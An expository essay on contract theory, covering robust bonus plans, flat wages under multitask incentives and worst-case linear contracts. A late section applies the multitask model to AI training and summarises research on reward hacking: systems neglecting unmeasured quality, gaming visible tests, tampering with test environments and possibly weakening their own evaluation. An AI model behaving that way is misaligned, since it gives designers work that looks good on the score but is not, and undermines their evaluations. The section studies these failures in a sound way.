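If effort x costs the agent x²/2, for x up to 1, and the worst shock is −s, the best slope is 1 − s. The agent gets 80 per cent of each extra unit of output if the worst shock is −0.2, 50 per cent if it is −0.5, and nothing once it reaches −1. So even with costly effort, pay flattens as the principal's knowledge of the worst case gets weaker. Carroll and Meng show that the principal cannot guarantee herself any profit if shocks are unlimited in both directions.

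### The cost of getting the bound wrong

If results have a known bound M, the answer changes from a constant payment to a linear one. This holds for the single manager and, by the third theorem in Lagziel and Lehrer's 2016 draft, for competing firms. The investor therefore needs to know M, and a wrong value can be expensive. In an invented example of their truncated plan, asset A pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 10, while asset B pays 2 for certain. The investor has never seen a result above 2, so she sets M = 2 and counts anything higher as 2. With k = 2 firms, the plan's slope of 1/(2Mk) is 1/8, so each extra unit of counted yield earns a firm 12.5 percentage points of the new money. After truncation, asset A has a mean of 0.2, and a firm that holds B against a rival in A expects 72.5 per cent of the money. Both firms choose B, and the investor expects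 a yield of 2 instead of 10.

With M = 100, nothing is truncated and both firms choose A. But an extra unit of yield now earns only 0.25 points, so a firm in A whose rival is in B expects just 52 per cent.

For values of M in between, the firms mix the two assets. A firm that puts a fraction α of its money into A gets 2 + 98α when A pays off and 2 − 2α when it does not. Putting more into A raises the firm's expected share until the good result reaches M. Beyond that point, further gains don't raise its share but larger losses still lower it, so the firm chooses α = (M − 2)/98.

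| M | Share earned per extra unit of counted yield | Money in A | Investor's expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 points | 0% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.25 points | 18% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 49% | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 points | 100% | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 points | 100% | 10.0 |

Above 100, a higher M gains the investor nothing and only brings the plan closer to a constant one.

Not every market contains an asset like A. *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies an agent who can gamble with his output at no cost, without changing its mean. To deter gambling, the principal makes the agent's utility a concave function of output, so that an extra unit of output adds no more to his utility when output is high than when it is low. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, linear pay maximises the principal's profit.

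Concavity is a weaker requirement than linearity, and it allows a capped payment. For output y of zero or more, the payment y/(1 + y) rises with output, never exceeds 1 and doesn't reward pointless gambles. A capped payment can therefore depend on results even when output is unbounded, as long as the contract only has to deter pointless gambles. This payment fails when a risk is worth taking, because the agent expects to be paid about 0.10 from asset A and 0.67 from asset B, so it prefers B.

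### Indifference and the cost of effort

Under a constant plan, every combination of choices is an equilibrium, so whether the plan is optimal depends entirely on what indifferent agents do. The usual assumption that they do what the principal prefers is mostly harmless, because a slightly larger reward for the preferred action would break the tie. This doesn't work for a constant plan, because by the two-firm theorem even a tiny reward for results leads to the wrong choice in some market.

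If indifferent firms pick between A and B at random, the investor expects 6 instead of 10. In their preprint, Lagziel and Lehrer call a constant plan "useless as a bonus plan", which seems fair if nothing else gives the firms a reason to choose well.

The problem is worse when a firm has to pay for the analysis that shows A is better than B. Under a constant plan, the firm gains nothing from the analysis, so it will not buy it even if the price is one dollar. Under the linear plan with M = 100, choosing A gains the firm 2 percentage points of the new money, worth $2,000 in annual fees if the new money is $10 million and the firm charges 1 per cent a year. A firm that looks one year ahead will skip any analysis that costs more than this, even though the analysis would raise the investor's expected yield from 2 to 10. With M = 1,000, the gain is $200. Adding firms also weakens the incentive,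 so with ten firms and M = 100, each would gain $400.

Lagziel and Lehrer leave a model of costly effort to future research, but they suggest that competition would help, because a firm whose rivals work hard would have a reason to do the same. Their formula does not support this. It subtracts the rivals' average result from the firm's, and the firm cannot change that average, so an extra unit of yield earns the firm the same amount whether its rivals work hard or not.

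A firm with a stake in its own results has a reason to choose well even under a constant plan. In the contest between two bonds, λ was the weight that a firm put on the value of the money it already managed. Lagziel and Lehrer point out that their linear plans remain optimal when λ is above zero. They do not discuss the effect on a constant plan, which is greater. The firm's share of the new money is fixed under such a plan, so it can change only the part of its payoff that equals λ times its expected yield, and it strictly prefers the best asset. Every equilibrium is then good for the investor in every market where choosing well is free.

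The two-firm theorem still holds after this change, though the proof uses slightly different markets. For any plan that rewards results, there is a market with two assets whose means are so close that the firm's own stake hardly affects its choice, and the bonus leads it to choose the worse asset. The constant plan is still the only universal plan for λ strictly between 0 and 1, and it is no longer useless. But it works because the firm's stake in the money it manages already gives it an uncapped linear payment, a fixed share of output.

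### Settling for less than exact optimality

Allowing a small tolerance does not make bonuses acceptable if stakes are unlimited, even though the demand for a plan that is exactly right everywhere looks like the least realistic assumption. In the rare-event market from the two-firm proof, a single agent with capped pay who earns more for y than for x also chooses the worse asset, however large the rare gain z is, so the investor's loss has no limit. A tolerance of 8 units therefore rules out the same plans as a tolerance of 8 million or of 99 per cent of the best available mean.

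Tolerance becomes useful once the investor knows something about the possible results. If results are never negative, her loss under the truncated plan is at most the amount by which truncation lowers the mean of the best asset. For asset A and M = 90, this is 0.1 × (100 − 90) = 1. Even without knowing the largest possible result, she can limit her loss to 250/M if she knows that the average squared result of every asset is at most 1,000 (for A it is exactly 1,000). Setting M = 250 then keeps the loss to 1 unit or less while still paying 0.1 points for each extra unit of yield.

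The firms' own stakes also limit the loss. A firm can gain at most all of the new money by choosing a worse asset, so it will give up at most (1 − λ)/λ in expected value per dollar invested, or about one cent when λ = 0.99.

*Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the principal loses when payments are capped, in a setting where effort is costly and no outcome is worth more than 1 to her. In one example, the agent can succeed half the time at almost no cost or always succeed at a cost of 1/4. Hard work also makes a rare outcome more likely, though still very unlikely. Without a cap, the principal offers an enormous prize for that outcome and nothing otherwise. The expected prize just covers the cost of hard work, so she keeps 3/4. With a cap, the prize is too small to matter, and she has to pay about 1/2 for every success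 to get hard work. This leaves her with at most 1/2, however high the cap, because the example can be adjusted to make the rare outcome even rarer.

Chen and colleagues also show that no fixed fraction of the best profit is safe under a cap. What capped contracts do satisfy is a mixed guarantee that allows for both a proportional loss and a fixed one:

best profit ≤ 2(log₂(1/ε) × best profit from a linear contract + ε), for any ε between 0 and 1/2.

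The guarantee rules out total failure when a substantial profit is possible, but it is weak. If the best profit is 1/2, the formula ensures less than a tenth of that.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* rules out almost every contract for a team because it requires the equilibrium to hold exactly. The agents share a single output that is zero unless all of them contribute. They know how their effort affects its mean but not its distribution, and their choices must form an equilibrium under every distribution with that mean. A straight-line contract can meet this requirement because its expected pay depends only on the mean. If any agent's contract is not a straight line, the only equilibrium that meets the requirement is for nobody to work. A contract that departs from a straight line by one cent fails as completely as a winner-takes-all prize, although so small a departure would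 presumably make very little difference to how a real team behaved.

An investor with a *prior* over markets can accept a plan that fails in unlikely markets. Suppose finding the better asset costs a firm the equivalent of 1 point of share, and a firm that skips the analysis ends up with the worse one. In ordinary markets, firms choose between assets that pay 2 and 1 for certain, and in rare markets they choose between A and B. With M = 20, firms do the analysis in both kinds of market, but in rare ones they put only 18 per cent of their money into A and the investor loses 6.5. With M = 100, they choose A in rare markets but skip the analysis in ordinary ones, where the investor loses 1. She should prefer M = 20 if the chance of a rare market is below about 13 per cent. A constant plan loses 1 in ordinary markets and 8 in rare ones, so it is worse than either linear plan at any probability.

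She could also revise the plan as she learns. Lagziel and Lehrer suggest that she base M on the highest result of previous years. But with M = 2 in this example, neither firm holds any of A, so she never sees a result above 2 and has no reason to raise M. If she instead sets M at twice the highest result so far, M starts at 4, and the firms hold just enough of A to reach 4 when it pays off. M then rises to 8 the next year and doubles again after each later payoff. It passes 100 after A has paid off five times, which takes 50 years on average.

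Faster learning requires deliberate experiments with different contracts. The usual aim, as *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023) defines it, is to find a contract within a chosen margin of the best one, with a chosen probability, in as few rounds as possible. Without a cap on payments, no number of rounds guarantees success, because the contract the principal needs might involve a larger payment than any she has tried. She can therefore hope only to match the best capped contract.

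Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds need not grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, provided that costlier actions lead to better outcomes and effort has diminishing returns. Their bound, without constants and logarithms, is m¹¹H¹⁰/ε²⁰ for m outcomes, a cap of H and a margin of ε. For three outcomes, a cap of 1 and a margin of 0.1, this still comes to about 10²⁵ rounds. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but both papers also assume that the agent faces the same problem in every round, which an investor in a changing market cannot count on.

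*Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang 2011) avoids that assumption. Its contracts adjust the agent's rewards over time to imitate a simple benchmark contract that limited liability rules out. They guarantee a level of performance, though not exact optimality, whatever process generates the returns, even one that never settles into a stable pattern. The principal does not need to know the market in advance.

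## Flat wages when part of the job cannot be measured

A flat wage may be best when an employer can measure only part of the work, even if she knows exactly what the job involves. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed wage. The critics can be right when the agent has two tasks, although in the standard one-task model the employer should usually tie some pay to even a noisy measure of effort.

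### Efforts, measures and a linear wage

The agent chooses an *effort vector* t = (t₁, …, tₙ), which lists how much effort goes into each task. The principal's benefit is B(t) and the agent's personal cost is C(t), both in money. The principal sees only measures such as x₁ = t₁ + ε₁, where ε₁ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ₁². A task she cannot measure at all has infinite variance. She pays a linear wage,

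w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β,

where each α is a commission rate and β is a salary.

The number r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. If the noise terms are independent, the risk in this wage is as bad for the agent as a certain loss of ½r(α₁²σ₁² + … + αₙ²σₙ²). The two parties' total surplus is the benefit minus the cost of effort and this cost of risk. The salary only divides the surplus between them, so the best commission rates maximize the total surplus.

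Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) give a justification for restricting wages to linear ones. They studied an agent who works continuously and can watch the results accumulate. Such an agent, if paid a bonus for reaching a monthly target, would be tempted to slack off once sure of reaching it. Under their assumptions, the best contract is linear in the final results, and the agent's effort stays constant.

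### The best commission rate

Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2, so the wage is αx₁ + β. Let B₁ and C₁ be the marginal benefit and marginal cost of effort on task 1, B₂ and C₂ the same for task 2, and C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ the second derivatives of the cost. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring.

The agent works on each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it, which means C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. If the principal wants one more unit of t₁, two things follow:

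- t₂ changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂, because C₂ has to stay at zero.
- α has to rise by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which we can call S.

The extra unit on task 1 adds B₁ − α to the surplus, the change in task 2 adds −B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, and the higher commission adds rσ²αS to the cost of risk. At the best commission these effects cancel out, so

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²S).

If the tasks don't affect each other's cost, C₁₂ is zero and the commission is B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), as in the usual single-task case. The commission is lower when the measure is noisier or the agent is more averse to risk, but it never reaches zero. If the tasks compete for the agent's effort, the principal must subtract from B₁ the value of the unmeasured work that the commission displaces.

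The formula assumes that the agent puts some effort into both tasks and that effort costs are strictly convex. It therefore doesn't cover the most important case for flat wages, in which the agent doesn't mind which task an hour goes to. In that case, if one task pays more per hour, the agent will spend every hour on it. To get both tasks done, the principal has to pay the same rate for each. She can't pay by the hour for a task she can't measure, so both rates must be zero and the wage must be flat.

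### A school with one test

Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week, and working T hours is as bad for her as losing (T − 40)² dollars. She spends t₁ of those T hours on basic skills and the other t₂ on thinking skills, and doesn't mind how she splits her time. Each hour on basic skills raises the class's test score by exactly one point, but no test covers thinking skills. The school values the week's teaching at 50√(t₁t₂) dollars, so neither kind of teaching is worth anything without the other.

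Under a flat wage the teacher works 40 hours and is willing to divide them equally, as the school asks. The benefit is $1,000 and her effort costs nothing. If the school adds a commission of $20 a point, she works 50 hours, all of them on basic skills, and the benefit falls to zero. Even a one-cent commission reduces the benefit to zero. If the school could see both kinds of hours, it would pay $25 for each, she would work 52.5 hours, and the surplus would be about $1,156. The surplus under the flat wage is about $156 lower, but the flat wage is still the best linear wage available.

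Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a building contractor whose timeliness is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not measurable. The best linear contract pays a flat wage if three conditions hold: the unmeasured work is essential, both tasks draw on the same attention, and the contractor does some work without incentives. This is true even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the principal can measure timeliness perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders for finishing on time, while commercial clients, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do.

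### When a commission is worth paying again

Exactly zero is a special answer, but the best commission can be very small under less extreme assumptions. Let the teacher's cost be

(t₁ − 20)² + (t₂ − 20)² + 2k(t₁ − 20)(t₂ − 20),

where k measures how strongly the tasks compete. With k = 1 this is the same cost as before. With k = 0 the tasks are independent, and with a negative k each makes the other easier. Her preferred week without incentives is now 20 hours of each. The test is still free of noise, and a flat wage still gives a surplus of $1,000.

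| k | Best commission per point | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $36.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | $1,444 |
| 0 | $20.4 | 30.2 | 20.0 | $1,125 |
| 0.5 | $6.7 | 24.4 | 17.8 | $1,027 |
| 0.8 | $1.3 | 21.8 | 18.5 | $1,005 |
| 1 | $0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | $1,000 |

At k = 0.8, the best commission improves on a flat wage by only $5, and a commission of $10 would cut the surplus to about $800. A school unsure of k would lose little by paying a flat wage but could lose a lot by setting the commission too high. At k = −0.5, the best commission is higher than the direct value of another hour on basic skills, because it also encourages teaching that the test doesn't measure.

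A commission of exactly zero can also be best over a range of cases. If an extra hour on basic skills is worth $10, an extra hour on thinking skills is worth $25 and k = 0.5, the numerator of the formula is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so the commission would be negative. The school would like to charge the teacher for good scores, but she could then raise her pay by spoiling the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if she can always lower scores at no loss to herself, the school should set the commission at zero.

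If k = 1 again and the school finds a poor measure of thinking skills, it should pay the same commission on both measures. The best rate is 25/(1 + 2rσ²) dollars, where σ² is the noise in the new measure, so with rσ² = 2 the rate is $5. The noise in the new measure limits the commission on the basic skills test too, even though that test is still perfect. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2018) concludes that it may be best for an employer not to reward performance on an accurate measure.

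For a flat wage to be better, the unmeasured task also has to be valuable enough. Suppose each kind of teaching has value without the other, with basic skills worth $25 an hour and thinking skills worth v dollars an hour. A $25 commission then produces 52.5 hours of basic skills and a surplus of $1,156. A flat wage produces 40 hours of whichever is worth more, so it yields a larger surplus only if v is above about 28.90.

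If the teacher dislikes every hour of work, she won't teach at all for a flat wage. A commission on the test doesn't help when thinking skills are essential, because she would teach only basic skills. The commission is worth paying if basic skills alone are worth $25 an hour. If working T hours has a cost to her of T² dollars, she would then work 12.5 hours and produce a surplus of $156.

The school can also give the two tasks to different teachers, so that they don't compete for the same teacher's effort. The surplus is $2,000 when two teachers on flat wages each do both tasks. It rises to about $2,137 when one teaches only basic skills for a commission of about $22 and the other teaches only thinking skills for a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that an employer should put hard-to-measure tasks in one job and easy-to-measure tasks in another. They add that some tasks,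 such as speed and care in the same piece of work, can't be separated.

A misleading measure calls for a weaker commission but not for a flat wage. Suppose a teacher's score counts real teaching and giving students the answers equally, but only the teaching has value, at $1 a unit. An amount e of either activity costs the teacher e²/2. With a commission of α, the teacher does α units of each, and the surplus is α − α², which is largest at α = 1/2. Cheating can be widespread in practice. Holmström reports that an investigation of Atlanta's 2009 tests found cheating at 44 of 56 schools.

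The evidence on how firms pay their staff fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Holmström and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies in which difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. According to Holmström, those employees earned fixed wages, while independent representatives earned only commission. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that an employer may want to protect customers' goodwill, which is hard to measure, or may find it easier to stop employees than independent representatives from selling rival products. Both explanations involve competing tasks, but the sales data don't show which one matters.

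### A different cause from the bonus-plan theorem

Lagziel and Lehrer note that the multitask model reaches a similar conclusion to theirs in a "completely different set-up". Their investor observes each firm's earnings, which are exactly what she wants, but doesn't know the market. In the multitask model, the school knows the teacher's job, her costs and the value of every hour, but its test measures only half of what the school wants. The school's problem involves no rare event with enormous stakes, and the flat wage has to be best only for this one job.

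The remedies therefore differ too. The investor can reward results if there is a reliable upper limit on them. An upper limit on test scores would not help the school, which needs a way to observe thinking skills or to separate them from basic skills.

Both models rely on what the agent does when pay gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. Unlike the indifferent investment firms, the teacher willingly works 40 hours, so the flat wage achieves most of what is possible. The result still depends on her dividing those hours as the school instructs. If she slightly preferred teaching basic skills, she might spend all her hours on them.

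### The multitask model applied to AI training

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the model to reward functions. A designer who asks a robot to fetch coffee has set it two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for letting other drivers in is much harder.

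Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned this comparison into a formal model. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In the model, an AI system's output has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N. The system responds to evaluation and divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The designer gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ if it covers it. The system behaves as if its own weights were

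- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

where λ, between 0 and 1, is now the influence of evaluation, and 1 − λ is how far the system has taken on the designer's goals.

Their main proposition is that every unmeasured dimension gets less effort than the designer would choose, which lowers the total value. Suppose there are two dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and quality is the square root of effort. The evaluation covers one of them with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 1/2. The system's weights are then 1 and 1/2, and it divides 100 units of effort 80 to 20. The designer would have chosen 50 and 50, so she loses about 5 per cent of the possible value. The proof is sound as long as every dimension gets some effort. If the designer would put the whole budget into one measured dimension, there may be no distortion.

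The equivalent of a flat wage in this model is setting all the reward weights to zero, which Wang and Huang exclude by requiring every rᵢ to be positive. The system's weights are then proportional to the designer's, and it divides its effort perfectly. Reward can only make this division worse, because the budget is fixed and the system already cares to some degree about the right things. That concern plays the same role as the 40 hours the teacher is willing to work. A system that had not yet learned the designer's goals would lack this concern, so the result is not a reason to train such a system without reward.

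Wang and Huang also define a *distortion index*, the system's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's, which they propose to calculate before a system is released. Whether a measured dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Wang and Huang incorrectly state that it gets too much if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. If the reward weight in the example is 0.8 instead of 1, the measured dimension has an index of 0.9 but still gets 76 units of effort instead of 50.

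Their second proposition assumes that each software tool a system uses adds at least one dimension of quality, as does each pair of tools that interact. It follows that the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If one pair in ten interacts and the evaluators add one check per tool, the checks cover at most 69 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, 17 per cent with 100 and 2 per cent with 1,000.

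Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion must grow as coverage falls, which does not follow. If the example has 100 equally important dimensions, with one still measured at a reward weight of 1, the measured dimension gets 3.9 units of effort instead of 1, and each of the others gets 0.97. Coverage falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but the loss also falls, from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because the reward distorts only a small part of the work. The loss could grow if the reward weight rose with the number of dimensions, but that isn't one of the proposition's assumptions.

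How widely the theorem applies also depends on what counts as measuring a dimension. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one, however sophisticated the evaluator. But a score equal to the designer's own weighted sum is also a single number, and maximising it causes no distortion. Wahi (2026) argues more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that one number can rank outputs perfectly for a given task. Problems arise when the score omits or misjudges something and the optimiser can exploit the error. The theorem therefore applies to evaluations that leave some dimensions out entirely, but it doesn't show that every real score does so.

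Wang and Huang report no experiment, but they propose varying the effort budget, the number of tools and the measured dimensions, then checking quality on the dimensions left out. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built a version of the distortion index into software for examining reward models. This version replaces the reward weights with a measure of how well a set of test cases covers each dimension. Nadaf lists experiments on two reward models, but they concern other parts of the software.

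*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a model was trained to answer questions about charts and rewarded only for the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Rewards that depended on the answer itself produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward. This fits the prediction that unmeasured quality gets less attention, although accuracy did not fall and the experiment did not test the theoretical model's formulas. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes neglect of unmeasured quality from exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests and tampering with the test environment, and advises against combining them in a single rate. Wang and Huang state propositions only about neglect, and conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to weaken the evaluation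 itself.

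## A fixed share of output as the best worst-case contract

Unlike the school, the shop owner can measure all of the output, but she may not know everything her salespeople can do. Carroll proved that if she judges every contract by its worst case, no contract does better than paying them a fixed share of output.

### The worst case when some actions are unknown

In Carroll's model, each action has a cost to the agent and a probability for each level of output. Output is never negative and has an upper limit. The principal knows some of the actions the agent can take. He may have others, and she has no idea how likely he is to have any particular one. An unknown action may cost him nothing, and it may produce a lot, a little or nothing.

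The principal announces a contract that pays the agent w(y) ≥ 0 for output y. Both are risk-neutral. The agent knows all the actions available to him and takes the one with the highest expected pay minus cost, breaking ties in the principal's favour. The principal knows only some of these actions, so her worst-case guarantee is her lowest expected payoff across all action sets that include the ones she knows.

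Suppose the principal knows of one action the agent can take, with an expected output of 100 and a cost to him of 25, which creates a surplus of 75. If she were sure that his only alternative was to do nothing, she could offer him a quarter of the output, which just covers his cost, and keep the whole surplus. But if he may have other actions, this contract guarantees her nothing. He gains nothing from the known action, so he would prefer any costless action that produces even a little output, and her three-quarters of that output could be close to zero.

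### The guarantee from a share of output

If she offers half of the output instead, the known job gives the agent 50 − 25 = 25. He will do something else only if it gives him at least as much. His pay is then at least 25, and since she keeps as much as she pays him, she also gets at least 25.

The argument is the same for any share α between 0 and 1. Let U be the most that the agent can expect to gain, after costs, from a known action. No action has a negative cost, and the agent can always fall back on the known actions, so

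expected pay ≥ expected pay − cost ≥ U.

For each unit that she pays, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units. It follows that

principal's expected profit ≥ U × (1 − α)/α.

She can't count on more than this, because under the half share the agent might have a free action with an expected output just above 50. He would slightly prefer it to the known job, and she would get only about 25.

Carroll notes that Chassang had already made this calculation. The new result was that no other contract gives a better guarantee.

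### Why no other contract does better

Suppose output can be 0, 50 or 150, and the known job yields 50 or 150 with equal probability, so its mean is still 100. The principal considers paying a bonus of 100 if output is 150 and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay for the known job is 50, the same as under the half share. But he might have a free action that yields 150 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. That action also gains him 25, but its expected output is only 37.5. The bonus therefore guarantees the principal only 12.5.

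Carroll's proof shows how to improve on a contract like this. On a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis, the bonus contract consists of the points (0, 0), (50, 0) and (150, 100). Each action's expected output and expected pay place it somewhere in the triangle between those points. The agent takes only actions with an expected pay of at least 25, and the worst of these for the principal is at (37.5, 25), on the triangle's upper-left edge.

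That edge lies on the straight line w = 2y/3, which the principal can offer as a contract. This contract pays the same as the bonus contract for outputs of 0 and 150, but it pays 33.3 instead of nothing for an output of 50. The agent's gain from the known job rises from 25 to 41.7. The principal now always keeps half as much as she pays the agent, the same ratio as in the bonus contract's worst case. Her guarantee therefore rises from 12.5 to 20.8. Cutting the agent's share from two-thirds to a half raises it to 25.

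The same steps work for any contract that guarantees a positive profit and at least as much as paying nothing. (Paying nothing needs separate treatment.) For such a contract there are constants κ and λ, with λ above zero, such that

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y) for every output y,

and the guarantee is exactly κ + λU. In the bonus example, κ is 0 and λ is 1/2. Replacing the inequality with an equation gives a new contract,

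w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

The new contract never pays less than the old one, so U cannot fall. The principal's profit now equals κ plus λ times the agent's pay, so her guarantee cannot fall either. If the new contract pays something even when output is zero, she can subtract that amount from every payment without affecting the agent's choice. The resulting contract pays the agent a fixed share of output, 1/(1 + λ).

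Other contracts sometimes do equally well. If the known job always produced exactly 100, a bonus of 50 for reaching 100 would also guarantee 25. Carroll shows that linear contracts are the only best ones if every known action, apart from doing nothing, can lead to every possible output.

The proof works even if the agent has only one unknown action, but that action must be able to have any distribution of output. If the principal knows that unknown actions are only small variations on the known ones, the theorem doesn't apply.

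### The best share

For a known action with expected output e and cost c, the guarantee from a share α is

(1 − α)(αe − c)/α = e + c − αe − c/α.

A larger share costs the principal more through the term αe but makes the agent's fallback more attractive, which reduces the term c/α. The two effects balance when e = c/α², so the best share is

α = √(c/e),

and the guarantee is

e + c − 2√(ce) = (√e − √c)².

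For an output of 100 and a cost of 25, the share is one half and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

| Agent's share | Agent's gain from the known job | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 15 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 50 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 75 | 0 |

The guarantee is only a third of the known surplus of 75. This fraction falls sharply as the cost of the work rises. The guarantee is 81 out of a surplus of 99 for a job that costs 1, but only 1 out of 19 for a job that costs 81.

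If the principal knows several actions, she should base the share on the one with the largest √e − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose the agent can also do a smaller job with an expected output of 64 and a cost of 4. Its surplus is 60 instead of 75, but basing the contract on it guarantees the principal (8 − 2)² = 36 and gives the agent a quarter of the output.

Economists often assume that the principal knows all the agent's possible actions and then consider only linear contracts, to keep the mathematics simple. Carroll warns that his theorem doesn't justify this, because the best share is different under that assumption. In the example with one known job, the best share would be a quarter instead of a half.

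### When the best share is zero, and when nothing helps

In the quiet town, waiting was free and brought expected sales of $300, while calling on customers cost $250 and brought $800. A half commission gives the owner $400 if the salesperson makes calls. But if he may have other actions, it guarantees the owner only $150, because he would prefer a free action that brings slightly more than $300 to making calls. The best share for calling is 56 per cent, which guarantees about $156. Waiting costs nothing, so the formula gives a share of zero and a guarantee of $300, and the owner should therefore pay the bare salary.

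This answer assumes that an indifferent salesperson chooses the free action that is best for the owner. The owner could avoid this assumption by paying a 1 per cent commission, which would guarantee her $297 however he broke ties, but the investor with two firms had no similar option.

If every known action costs the agent something, a contract that pays nothing doesn't guarantee the principal any profit, since the agent may have an unknown action that costs him nothing and produces nothing. If no known action has an expected output above its cost, no contract can guarantee a profit.

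The agent may also benefit privately from a bad action, for instance by taking things home. Carroll allows for this by adding the largest possible private benefit to the cost of every known action. If that benefit is 11, the job that costs 25 is treated as costing 36, so the best share rises to 60 per cent and the guarantee falls to 16. With a private benefit of 39, the share is 80 per cent and the guarantee is 4. A private benefit of 75 equals the job's whole surplus, and no contract then guarantees anything. Carroll concludes that the model does not suit cases where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

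### Selling the project to the agent

Without limited liability, the principal could guarantee herself much more. She could let the agent keep all the output in return for a payment of 75, owed whatever the output. The known job would then give him 100 − 75 − 25 = 0, just enough for him to accept, and he would keep any extra gain from a better action. She would be certain of 75, three times her guarantee under the half share. No contract he would accept can guarantee her more, because the known job may be the best action available to him.

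But an agent who works hard and produces nothing still owes the principal 75. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) objects that a salesperson doesn't usually buy the company from its owner. The argument for sharing output therefore requires a minimum payment to the agent, but that minimum need not be zero. If the law sets a different minimum, the best contract pays that amount plus a share of output.

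An agent with other job offers may also insist on a minimum expected gain, say 30 after costs. The principal could provide this by adding a fixed payment of 5 to the half share, but that would reduce her guarantee from 25 to 20. She does better by raising his share to 55 per cent, which also gives him 30 and guarantees her about 24.5. Carroll proves that, in general, the best contract is still a share of output with no fixed payment.

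### Why the answer is not a constant payment

Carroll's answer differs from Lagziel and Lehrer's partly because he doesn't require a contract to be exactly optimal in every environment, which no contract in his model could be. If the agent can only do the known job or nothing, the best contract pays him a quarter of the output and earns the principal 75. If he also has a free action with an expected output of 90, the best contract pays nothing and earns her 90. The half share earns her only 50 in the first case and 45 in the second, but its worst-case payoff is higher than any other contract's.

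The principal in Carroll's model also knows at least one profitable action the agent can take. She uses it to work out the least the agent will gain, and because they split output in fixed proportions, this also gives her a minimum. A constant payment doesn't tie the agent's gain to hers, so it never guarantees her more than zero when every known action costs the agent something. The investment firms had no such costs.

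Limits on pay matter too. Suppose the known job produces 10,000 with 1 per cent probability and otherwise nothing. Its mean is still 100 and its cost 25, so half of the output still guarantees 25, but the agent gets 5,000 when he succeeds. If the principal could never pay more than 2,500, rewarding success could at best cover his cost, and no contract would guarantee her a profit. A job with the same mean but a rarer, larger success would need an even higher limit. Carroll avoids the problem by assuming that output has a maximum and that pay can rise with output up to that maximum.

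### Other kinds of partial knowledge

All the worst cases above involve an agent who can produce something for nothing, which is often unrealistic. Carroll therefore considers a principal who knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. A linear contract is still best if this minimum cost is a convex function of expected output. It may not be if the minimum cost also depends on risk. For example, the best contract may include a term in the square of output when the minimum cost is high for steady output but low for erratic output with the same mean.

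Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen consider a principal who knows every action the agent can take, along with its cost and expected output, but doesn't know how output varies around that expectation. Linear pay again gives the best worst-case guarantee. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* gives a short proof for a single measure of output. Suppose output lies between 0 and 100, and the principal offers a bonus of 40 for reaching 80. She knows that hard work produces 80 on average. It might produce exactly 80 every time, or it might produce 100 four times in five and nothing otherwise. In the second case the agent's expected bonus is only 32, the same as he would expect from a 40 per cent share of output.

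If every action leads only to the two extreme outputs, any contract pays the same as a straight line through its end points. The expected payment from a straight line depends only on average output, so the line does equally well under every other distribution with the same averages. The original contract's worst case therefore cannot be better than the line's. If hard work costs the agent 35, the bonus and the 40 per cent share may both fail to induce it, but a share of 43.75 per cent is certain to be enough.

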